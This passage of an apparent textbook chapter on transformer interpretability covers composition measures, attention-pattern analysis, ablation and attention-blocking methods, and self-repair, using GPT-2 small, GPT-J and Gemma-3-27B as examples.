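In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended the decomposition to the QK and OV matrices of every head and both weight matrices of every MLP. They gave each component an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. For most matrices, lowering the mask replaces the component's normal input with its input from a contrast prompt. They then optimized the masks to keep few components while changing the model's predictions as little as possible.

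On indirect object identification and two other tasks, a small share of the components nearly reproduced the original behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues also found that name mover heads contain several overlapping subfunctions, each aligned with its own direction. A claim that "head 9.9 does X" may therefore be too coarse in the same way as a composition score for the whole head. But the masks depend on the task's prompts, so the method no longer uses the weights alone. The optimizer also finds only one small set of sufficient components, and there may be others. Other methods use singular vectors to trace connections on a single prompt.

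### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues handled unequal strengths differently, by ignoring strength. Their measure, the Projection Kernel, compares all the directions the earlier head can write with those the later head can read through its query, key or value weights. In GPT-2 small, each set of directions is a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

The comparison uses principal angles. Take one unit vector from each subspace and choose them so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. Then choose another pair in the same way, with each new vector perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace, and continue until all $m$ dimensions are used up. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

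$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^T U'\|_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. The kernel is $m$ if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. When some directions coincide exactly and all the others are perpendicular, the kernel equals the number of shared directions. In the toy case, the earlier head writes to the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the later head reads from the plane of $e_2$ and $e_3$, so the kernel is 1 out of a possible 2.

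For random subspaces, the kernel averages $m^2/d$, which is 5.33 out of a maximum of 64 in GPT-2 small. If every direction in both subspaces has strength 1, the kernel equals $(m \times \text{composition score})^2$. A kernel of 5.33 then corresponds to a composition score of 0.036, the same random baseline as before.

The toy case also reveals a weakness that the kernel shares with component scores. Here are all three measures, first with the original numbers and then with the earlier head writing $e_2$ a thousand times more weakly:

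| Measure | $e_2$ written with strength 1 | $e_2$ written with strength 0.001 | Random level in a stream of 768 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-matrix composition score | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.036 |
| Score of the $e_2$ component | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Projection Kernel (maximum 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

The component score doesn't change with the component's strength, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, and the kernel doesn't use strength. Either can therefore pick out a connection that is too weak to matter, so the deletion experiment was necessary.

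### Wiring diagrams

A researcher can use any of these measures to draw a wiring diagram of the model, with heads as points and high-scoring connections as lines. Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried this on a two-layer attention-only model. The kernel for K-composition was large for only two pairs of heads, each pairing one of the two strongest previous-token heads with the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for one of these pairs, small for the other, and noisier overall.

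For GPT-2 small, they drew the top 20 of the 9,504 connections of each type. The query connections include those from S-Inhibition Head 8.10 to Name Mover Head 9.6 and to two backup heads, as Wang and colleagues' account would predict. The key connections include several from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component in this type of connection. The two results are compatible if the heads share many directions, none of which stands out alone.

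The value connections are harder to interpret. Only one of the 20, from 10.0 to 11.3, joins two heads with known roles in the indirect object task. The connection from 3.0 to 8.6 is missing, although decomposition had detected it. A channel of one or two dimensions can add at most 2 to a kernel that is already about 5 for random heads, so such a channel is easy to miss. Known connections from the Duplicate Token and induction heads to the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads are also missing, even from a diagram with the top 30 connections of each type. A connection's absence from the diagram is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

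Head 4.7, which had no known role in the task, also stood out in the diagram. It looks like a hub, because its value weights overlap with what many earlier heads write, and many later heads can read what it writes. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it was an Identity Head, one that attends mainly to its own position. They then measured its attention on repeated random tokens and found that it put an average of 0.36 on its own position. That is unusually high for a head outside the earliest layers, but far below the 0.97 of head 0.3, so the label fits 4.7 only loosely. It's also unclear what such a hub would contribute, since the residual stream already carries information forward at the same position, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave this question open.

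Over all pairs of heads, the kernel and the composition score agree fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair can qualify with one high score and one ordinary score. Still, a researcher would take a shortlist from the top of the ranking, and the two measures produce quite different shortlists.

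Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the shortlists by testing how well each measure's top pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be roughly 0.25 for a random one, since 36 is a quarter of the 144 heads.

| Measure | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
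| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of weights can be rotated to match another. It did best on value connections, where the kernel was only slightly better than chance. In two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the kernel had the best average of the measures tested, but it was not the best for every type of connection.

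This test counts heads rather than verified connections, so a measure gets credit for linking two known heads even if they don't interact. It also penalizes a measure for finding real connections that serve other tasks. The results suggest that the kernel is better than the composition score at locating a circuit's heads, but they are weaker evidence about which of those heads communicate with each other.

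### What weights cannot show

Head 8.3 connects strongly to head 9.9, but the connection matters little for the indirect object task. When Merullo and colleagues searched for components that compose with 9.9's queries, component 8.3.0 had the highest score, above even the S-Inhibition Heads. Yet deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so someone choosing a route for this task by composition score alone would have started with the wrong head. On other text, 8.3 seems to attend to plausible next words. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it put about 35% of its attention on "book", compared with about 5% when the noun didn't suit the verb. Adding the component's output to the stream raised 9.9's attention to the words that 8.3 attends to from 9% to 12% on average, but inconsistently.

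Weights also contain no token positions. Head 8.6 can affect a query of 9.9 only if it writes at the position where 9.9 forms that query, and whether it does depends on the prompt. The measures treat all inputs to the earlier head as equally likely, or ignore them, whereas real activations lie more along some directions than others.

The score also omits MLPs, as path expansion does. If an MLP converts one head's output into a different direction before another head reads it, the two heads may form an important route despite having a low score.

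Folding normalization into the neighbouring matrices leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that such preprocessing can substantially change composition scores. Published scores are therefore comparable only if researchers prepared the weights in the same way.

Rotary position embeddings cause a more basic problem for Q- and K-composition. They make the QK circuit vary with the distance between the two tokens, so there is no single QK matrix to put into the formula. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. V-composition is unaffected, because the rotation doesn't enter the OV matrix. The kernel can still be calculated, because it uses the query and key weights separately, and rotating a query afterwards doesn't change which directions of the residual stream the head reads. But the kernel can't be used to predict how much attention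 those directions will produce at a given distance.

Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value weights. The heads in a group then have the same kernel for keys and for values, so we can't tell from the weights which of them is the receiver. Yamagiwa and colleagues found such ties in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and left that model out of their search for hubs. None of the models they studied has more than a billion parameters.

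## Reading attention patterns

A researcher can use a model's weights to identify heads that might communicate, but not to tell whether they do so at the right place in a sentence, because the weights contain no token positions. Attention patterns supply the positions. To look for relay heads in the running example, a researcher runs GPT-2 small once and records how much each of its 144 heads attends from the final "to", at position 13, to the second "John", at position 9. A head with a high attention weight between these tokens can copy information from position 9 to position 13, so it is a candidate for an experiment.

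### Nominating candidates

One prompt can't show how a head behaves in general, especially if the text is famous. Elhage and colleagues gave this warning when they displayed their heads' attention over the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The weights should therefore be averaged over many prompts. Templates put the second "John" at different positions, so the average has to follow the word's role rather than its position. The spread matters too, because a head that puts all its attention on "John" in half the prompts and none in the rest has the same mean as one that always puts half its attention there.

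Averaging attention over heads can hide a large change in a single head. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigated why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. Where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction, averaged over heads and layers, was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, raising one head's attention weight from 0.1 to 0.5 changes such an average by only 0.0004. The result is evidence against a broad shift in attention, but one or two relay heads could still have behaved differently.

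Contrast prompts help show what a head's attention depends on. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", for example, the Name Mover Heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names. A change like this suggests that the information under test reaches the head's queries or keys. But a head that relays the information through its values can have the same pattern on both prompts. A previous-token head, for example, attends one position back whatever the word there is, and what it copies depends on that word.

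Random repeated tokens give a stricter test of a few kinds of head. If 50 random tokens are followed by the same 50, the token at position 70 also occurs at position 20, so a duplicate-token head should attend to position 20, an induction head to position 21 and a previous-token head to position 69. Uniform attention over the 71 available positions would give each position 0.014. Because the tokens are random, a head can't do well by relying on ordinary word statistics. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found passed this test on a random sequence that occurred three times. But a head that depends on names or grammar may have nothing to respond to there, so a low score is weak evidence about its role elsewhere.

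### Resting positions and value-weighted attention

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to copy. Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head with no match attends to the first token, where the head's value vector is small. The raw attention pattern then shows a strong connection to the first token, even though the head moves almost no information from it.

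Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for this by measuring the length of the vector that the head adds from each position:

$$A_{ij}\,\|W_{OV}\,x_j\|$$

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, where the transformed vector has length 0.5, and 0.1 on "John", where it has length 8. The contributions have lengths 0.45 and 0.8, so "John" contributes more despite its much lower weight. Elhage and colleagues used nearly the same correction, called value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector before the output matrix $W_O$ acts on it. The two versions can differ because $W_O$ may lengthen some vectors more than others.

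The correction made a large difference in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads text in both directions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on 992 Wikipedia passages. Its heads put very high weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors from that token were small. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also seems to use vector length to limit the contribution of common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

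Value-weighted attention measures only the length of the vector from each position. Vectors from two positions can cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that does little to guide the receiver, as with the strongest components of the S-Inhibition Heads. The measure can't distinguish the Name Mover Heads from the Negative Name Mover Heads, which also attend to names but lower their logits. It is best used to discard resting positions before testing the heads that remain.

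### Following attention through several layers

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace attention from a late layer back to the input. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths between two positions, which amounts to multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could pass between the two positions. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that use the same pipe share its capacity.

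Suppose a later head at position 13 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 9 and 0.1 on itself. In the layer before, a head at position 9 puts 0.8 on position 3 and 0.2 on itself, and at position 13 it attends only to itself. The route from position 3 to position 13 has weight 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is also the weight between those positions in the virtual attention head's pattern.

Abnar and Zuidema also allow for the information that stays at each position in the residual stream. They average each attention matrix $W_{att}$ with the identity matrix:

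$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

The two steps shrink to 0.45 and 0.4, and the results for position 13 change considerably:

| Input position | Product of raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 13 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The flow values don't sum to 1 because the method calculates each one separately. All three columns describe the same two heads, so none of these numbers is a measured share of the information. The equal split between attention and residual stream is an assumption. In a real model, the size of a head's output relative to the vector it is added to varies.

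For simplicity, Abnar and Zuidema averaged over the heads in each layer. With 12 heads per layer and only one relevant head in each, averaging reduces the raw product from 0.72 to 0.72/144 = 0.005. To find a particular route, one has to multiply the patterns of individual heads.

The product of two heads' attention weights doesn't account for what the heads copy. If the later head doesn't read what the earlier one wrote, no information passes between them, however large the weights are.

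The product also leaves out influence through queries and keys, so it can be too high or too low. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", suppose the induction head at position 8 puts 0.9 on "sat", and the previous-token head at "sat" puts 0.8 on the earlier "cat". The induction head copies "sat" and uses "cat" only to find the match, but the product of 0.72 suggests that the pair copies "cat" to the end of the text. In the indirect object task, the product can be too low. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 changes the query that makes Name Mover Head 9.9 attend to "Mary". But if 8.6 puts 0.9 on the second "John" and 9.9, which is attending to "Mary", puts only 0.02 on its own position, the product is 0.018.

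Rollout and flow were designed to estimate which input tokens matter, and in Abnar and Zuidema's main test they did this better than raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out input words one at a time to measure their importance. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a sentiment classifier, where importance was measured using gradients, rollout and flow barely improved on raw attention, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 compared with 0.09. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these tests compared the two methods only with raw attention, and that none of the benchmarks defined importance independently of the model.

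In GPT-style models, rollout also favors early tokens, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, suppose there are three positions and two layers, and every head spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it. Without the residual correction, rollout from the last position gives 0.61 to the first token, 0.28 to the second and 0.11 to the third. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend normalizing for the number of positions each token can attend to.

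### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two things that should be true if it does: words with high attention should also be important by other measures, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. The tests mainly used bidirectional recurrent networks, which process the text word by word in both directions and then combine the results with a single attention layer.

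Jain and Wallace found little support for the correlation premise. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.44 on film reviews, and 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes of newsgroup posts. In a simpler network, where each word's vector contained information about that word only, the correlations rose to about 0.67 and 0.77. Attention therefore matched the importance measure much more closely when the network had not already mixed information between positions.

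Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. To test this, they searched for very different weights that left the prediction the same. In one negative film review, the original attention was focused on "waste". When they moved it to "was", the output stayed at 0.01. In their view, the original weights were therefore no better an explanation than the new ones.

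Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected this second argument. They pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. A classifier that reduces a review, 179 tokens long on average, to one number can reach that number with many different weightings. Jain and Wallace had also set the weights directly for each text, without using the parameters that normally produce them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would attend that way.

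Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for such a model. They succeeded in training new networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, the imitator's F1 score of about 0.91 matched the original's. But when they used the imitator's attention to weight the words in a simple network that processed each word without context, that network scored 0.70, compared with 0.905 for the original attention and 0.863 for equal weights. On the anaemia diagnosis dataset, one of four, the imitator's weights worked as well as the original ones.

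"Attention is not not Explanation" also found that some of the tasks were poor tests. Fixing attention to equal weights lowered the score on one news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960. If the model hardly needs attention for a task, we can't learn much about what attention explains by changing it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, whereas a faithful one describes how the model actually reached its prediction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit this work with arguing that causal intervention is necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't go that far, but intervening is still sound advice here, because a claim about the route information takes through a model requires a faithful explanation.

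### What this means for indirect routes

The correlation problem is at least as serious in a transformer, because every attention layer mixes information between positions. For example, head 3.0 writes the position of the earlier "John" at the second "John", and five layers later head 8.6 attends to the second "John" and copies that position, among other information. Someone who reads the pattern as "the model uses the word at position 9" correctly identifies where head 8.6 attends but misses where the information came from.

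If a researcher forces head 9.9 to attend elsewhere and the answer doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, or backup heads may have taken over. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights set by hand also applies, because the forced pattern may be one that no combination of earlier heads would produce.

Reading an induction head's attention pattern is useful but can mislead. Elhage and colleagues found that, for many tokens, the model's behaviour can be explained by an induction head attending to an earlier token and predicting that it will recur. But the induction head's pattern doesn't reveal the previous-token head that made the match possible. The previous-token head's own pattern shows only that it attends one position back, which looks too trivial to matter.

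Gradients may not reveal how an earlier head affects where an induction head attends. When a softmax gives a position the weight $p$, the derivative of that weight with respect to the position's score is $p(1-p)$. This derivative is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A gradient-based measure can therefore attribute the least influence to the earlier head when the induction head's attention is most concentrated on one position. Methods that split attention scores into contributions from earlier features address this problem.

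### From attention to a causal test in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where a language model holds the rhyme while it writes the second line of a couplet. They used attention to choose heads and then tested them. In one prompt, the first line ended with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the contrast prompt replaced "fright" with "fear". Each first line ended with a comma and a newline, so the newline was the last token before the model began the second line.

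They first copied the whole residual vector at one position and layer from the contrast run into the original run, then counted how many completions rhymed with the contrast word. Each rate is based on 100 completions, 20 for each of five prompt pairs. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, replacing the vector at the rhyme word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing the vector at the newline then became more effective, reaching a rate of 63% at layer 33. Something had apparently moved the rhyme information forward from the rhyme word to the newline.

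Replacing the output of any single head in layers 27 to 45 at the newline had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui therefore ranked the heads by their attention from the newline to the rhyme word, in both the original and the contrast runs. Three heads attended almost exclusively to the rhyme word: 30.4 (with a weight of about 0.99), 28.14 (0.97) and 28.15 (0.95). Heads 30.5 and 28.29 ranked next. Ma and Rui then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads together.

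This simple replacement uses each head's output from a full contrast run. Ma and Rui also used a two-stage form of path patching, a method that limits a change to a chosen connection. First, they ran the original prompt with only the vector at the rhyme word replaced, and saved the selected heads' outputs at the newline. Then they ran the original prompt again, replacing only those heads' outputs at the newline with the saved ones.

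| What they replaced at the newline | Completions with the contrast rhyme |
|---|---|
| Whole residual vector, at the best layer | 63% |
| Top one, two or three heads | Near 0% |
| Top five heads, simple replacement | 46% |
| Top five heads, two-stage | 57% |
| Top fifteen heads, two-stage | 32% |
| Random heads, two-stage | 0% |

The top five heads reproduced 73% (46/63) of the effect of replacing the whole vector, or 90% (57/63) in the two-stage test. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline had no effect. Together with the random control, these results are good evidence that heads among these five can carry the rhyme to the newline, which the ranking alone couldn't have established.

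Attention was less reliable as a guide to each head's importance. The three heads with weights of at least 0.95 had almost no effect together, and the effect appeared only after Ma and Rui added heads with much lower weights. All five heads may have to change before the rhyme does, or heads 30.5 and 28.29 may account for most of the effect as a pair. Adding heads in order of attention can't distinguish these possibilities. The two-stage test also doesn't show how heads within the group affect one another, because in the first run the layer 30 heads could respond to what the layer 28 heads had just written at the newline.

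The 90% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only five prompt pairs. The 95% interval for the 63% reference runs from 48% to 78%, and the interval for the recovered share extends past 100%. Five heads also gave the best result in a sweep over the number of heads. Rates for five to nine heads ranged from 44% to 57%, so choosing the highest probably inflates the 90% figure somewhat.

Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B showed a clear handoff of rhyme information from the rhyme word to the newline. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a simple classifier could also read rhyme information from the vector at the newline, but replacing that vector had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models still relied on the rhyme word. So information can reach a position without the model using it there.

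The study also doesn't identify a receiver. Some later component must read the newline's vector while the model writes the second line, but the experiments cover only the heads that write that vector. Ma and Rui caution that the vector might influence the rhyme only when an experimenter replaces it, and they suggest further tests of whether the model reads it during normal generation.

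## Removing heads and blocking attention

Attention patterns can suggest that a head matters, but a researcher has to intervene to find out whether the model depends on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means replacing a head's output and measuring how much the logit difference falls. The result depends on what replaces the output and on how later components respond to the change.

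### What replaces the output

Later layers always receive some vector from a head, so removing the head means replacing its output with a different vector. The usual replacements are the zero vector, the head's average output over many prompts, and its output on one other prompt (resample ablation).

Suppose that a head writes 6 in some direction of the residual stream when the first name is the repeated one, and 4 when the second name is. The average is 5, and the information consists of a difference of 1 above or below it. For a prompt that repeats the first name, the choices are:

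| Replacement | Value | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The information and the constant level of 5 | Nothing |
| Mean | 5 | The information | The constant level |
| Prompt that repeats the second name | 4 | The original information | The constant level, with the opposite information added |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which makes zero an arbitrary value. In the example, zero is five units from the average, while the information moves the output by only one unit. A later head that responds to low values, which indicate "second name repeated", would respond very strongly to zero. Zero ablation would then push the model towards the wrong name on half the prompts and the right name on the other half.

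Mean ablation removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share, such as the fact that the head is writing a name. But the mean may be a vector that the head never produces, like the 5 in the example. Resample ablation uses a real output from another prompt, but this adds that prompt's information. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, these removed the tested layer's direct effect, but results varied substantially between replacements.

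*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all three on one scale. Let $a$ be the component's value on the original prompt, $a'$ its value on a contrast prompt, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the original value with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

The dose is 1 if nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for a full swap. In the example, $a$ is 6 and $a'$ is 4, so zero ablation gives a dose of −5, five times as far past the midpoint as a full swap. On the opposite prompt, zero ablation gives a dose of +5, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. With real prompts, the dataset average may not fall at the midpoint of a given pair either. Two experiments that both "remove" a head may therefore remove quite different amounts of the same signal.

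A researcher can also disable a head's choice of positions while leaving its OV circuit intact. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaced the attention weights of chosen heads with equal weights over all available positions. At position 13 of the running example, each of the 14 positions would get a weight of about 0.07. The head would still copy a little from the second "John", but it could no longer attend to it more than to other positions.

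### Blocking attention between two positions

Replacing a head's output at one position removes everything the head copied there, from all source positions. To test movement between two particular positions, researchers block attention by setting the attention score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ before the softmax. The weight $A_{ij}$ becomes zero, so position $i$ gets nothing from position $j$ through that head. As *Back to the Question* (2026) notes, the model's parameters and all its other attention connections stay the same.

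The weights on those other connections do change, because they must still sum to 1. The softmax rescales each of them:

$$A'_{ik} = \frac{A_{ik}}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

Suppose an S-Inhibition Head at position 13 puts 0.6 of its attention on the second "John", 0.3 on the first token and 0.1 on "gave". Blocking "John" before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The head now copies 2.5 times as much from "gave", which could also affect the answer. If the head had put 0.99 on "John", the remaining weights would grow a hundredfold. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this increase, but then the weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in normal operation.

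Rescaling can also hide a real connection. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Blocking one of the attended positions moves all the attention to the other, whose value is also 1, so the output doesn't change. Someone who blocked each position separately would conclude that the head used neither, but blocking both would reveal that the output depends on them.

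### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for most later work of this kind in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. For example, the correct continuation of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple".

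One experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music"). The block covered all heads in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, and the window was moved through the model. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

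To find out what happened at the subject before that, Geva and colleagues set the MLP or attention updates at its last token to zero, ten layers at a time. They applied the unembedding to the vector at that token and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were related to the subject. In the intact model, this share rose to nearly 50%, and the early MLPs contributed most of it. In their account, early MLPs collect facts about the subject at its last token, and later attention heads use the relation, already present at the prompt's last position, to extract the right fact. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

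The finding about the role of early MLPs comes from particular GPT models and may not hold for newer ones. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the last subject token.

### Windows, controls and parallel paths

Blocking a single layer often isn't enough, because the information stays in the residual stream at its original position and heads in the next layer can still copy it. For this reason, *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, blocks windows of neighbouring layers as well as all layers at once. Blocking all layers tests whether the connection matters anywhere, and blocking a window helps to find the layers where it matters. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses windows of three layers and reports that its conclusions hold for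 other window sizes.

Blocking attention in every head across a wide window of layers also does more damage unrelated to the question. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore includes controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. The model chooses between options that each have a marker, a name and a description. In separate runs, the researchers blocked attention from the marker to the description, from the marker to the name, and from the name to the description. These tests can distinguish a direct connection from an indirect one, in which information from the description moves first to the name's position and then to the marker's.

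If information can travel both directly and through intermediate tokens, blocking one path may have little effect. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), answers survived in 99.7% of cases with the direct path blocked and in 90.6% with the indirect path blocked. A surviving answer therefore doesn't show that the blocked path was unused.

The measure of success also needs care. Geva and colleagues reported the relative change in probability, as does *Map the Flow* (2025) for models that answer questions about videos:

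$$\text{Relative change} = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

A drop in probability from 0.50 to 0.20 and a drop from 0.05 to 0.02 are both −60% changes, although the model started out much less confident in the second case. The change in logit difference would also show whether a competing answer had gained.

*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) also used blocking to study how a model builds up its representation of an image. It prevented image tokens from attending to any token that the model had assigned to a chosen class. This tests whether image tokens correct one another through attention or their representations improve without it.

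### Removing one kind of composition

Neither ablation nor blocking isolates a single kind of composition. Removing a previous-token head, for example, changes both the keys and the values of later heads. Elhage and colleagues devised a procedure that isolates V-composition by freezing attention patterns. They had seen no important virtual attention head in their two-layer model, but many weak ones might still have had a meaningful combined effect.

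The procedure runs the same text through the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream instead. The prediction now uses only the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding.
3. Run it with the saved patterns again. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. The prediction now also includes paths through one head.
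4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition allows chains with one more head.

At every step, the researcher records the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. The change in loss from one step to the next is the marginal effect of the chains just added.

Consider a toy model with one head in each of two layers. It has no token positions, and its residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. The earlier head doubles what it reads, and the later head triples what it reads.

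| Step | Added for earlier head | Added for later head | Final value | Longest chain included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No heads |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | One head |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | Two heads |

Step 3 uses the later head's output from the previous run, which was 3 because the head read only the starting value. During step 3, the head reads 1 + 2 = 3 and produces 9, which step 4 uses. The final value rises by 6 from step 3 to step 4, which equals the virtual head's contribution (2 × 3 × 1).

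In the two-layer model, chains of two heads had only a small marginal effect. Most of the benefit from attention came from individual heads, particularly those in the later layer. But this result doesn't measure Q- or K-composition, because the saved attention patterns keep the effects of both. For example, an induction head still attends to the right token after the procedure removes the previous-token head's output from the residual stream.

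A simpler variant removes one head and keeps all the attention patterns from the original run. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) calls this pattern-preserving ablation. The ablation removes the head's direct effect and its influence on later values, but not its influence on later queries and keys. In that study, it gave results similar to those of full ablation.

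The two methods should give very different results on the indirect object task. If a researcher removed S-Inhibition Head 8.6 but kept the Name Mover Heads' attention on "Mary", 8.6 would probably look unimportant, because it mainly affects the Name Mover Heads' queries. For example, if removing 8.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.0 normally but by 0.1 with the attention patterns preserved, about 0.9 of the drop would depend on changes in later attention.

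One can also remove an earlier head's output from only one of a later head's inputs, leaving the residual stream unchanged, as Adhikari did in the tiny model trained on the indirect object task. Accuracy fell far more without V-composition than without K-composition, although the paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions".

Subtracting the output completely is a form of zero ablation, so some of each drop could come from giving the later head an input unlike any it received in training. The drops also show only what this trained model relies on. Adhikari trained another model with two heads in a single layer, where heads cannot compose, and it solved the task perfectly.

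### Backup heads

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference. When a researcher removes it, a backup head that previously contributed nothing supplies 1.8. The logit difference falls by only 0.2, so the ablation measures a tenth of the head's actual contribution.

This is why removing all three Name Mover Heads could reduce the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues found the backups by searching the damaged model for heads that directly affected the logits, and selected the eight strongest. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

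Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure such self-repair by comparing the change in the output with the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

They apply this formula to the logit of the correct next token, but it also works for the logit difference. In the invented example, the result is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8. The formula measures only direct effects, so it can't reveal backups for a head such as 3.0, which has no direct effect on the prediction. For those heads, researchers need to look for backups in what the later relay heads receive.

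### How much later components restore

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and removed whole attention or MLP layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because other layers may also depend on the removed layer. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially.

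Across the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. This compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variance. This doesn't mean the model restored 92% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads while models processed ordinary text, so their results don't depend on one narrow task. They tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data, and found self-repair for many late heads, both there and in several other model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

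### Erasure of earlier outputs

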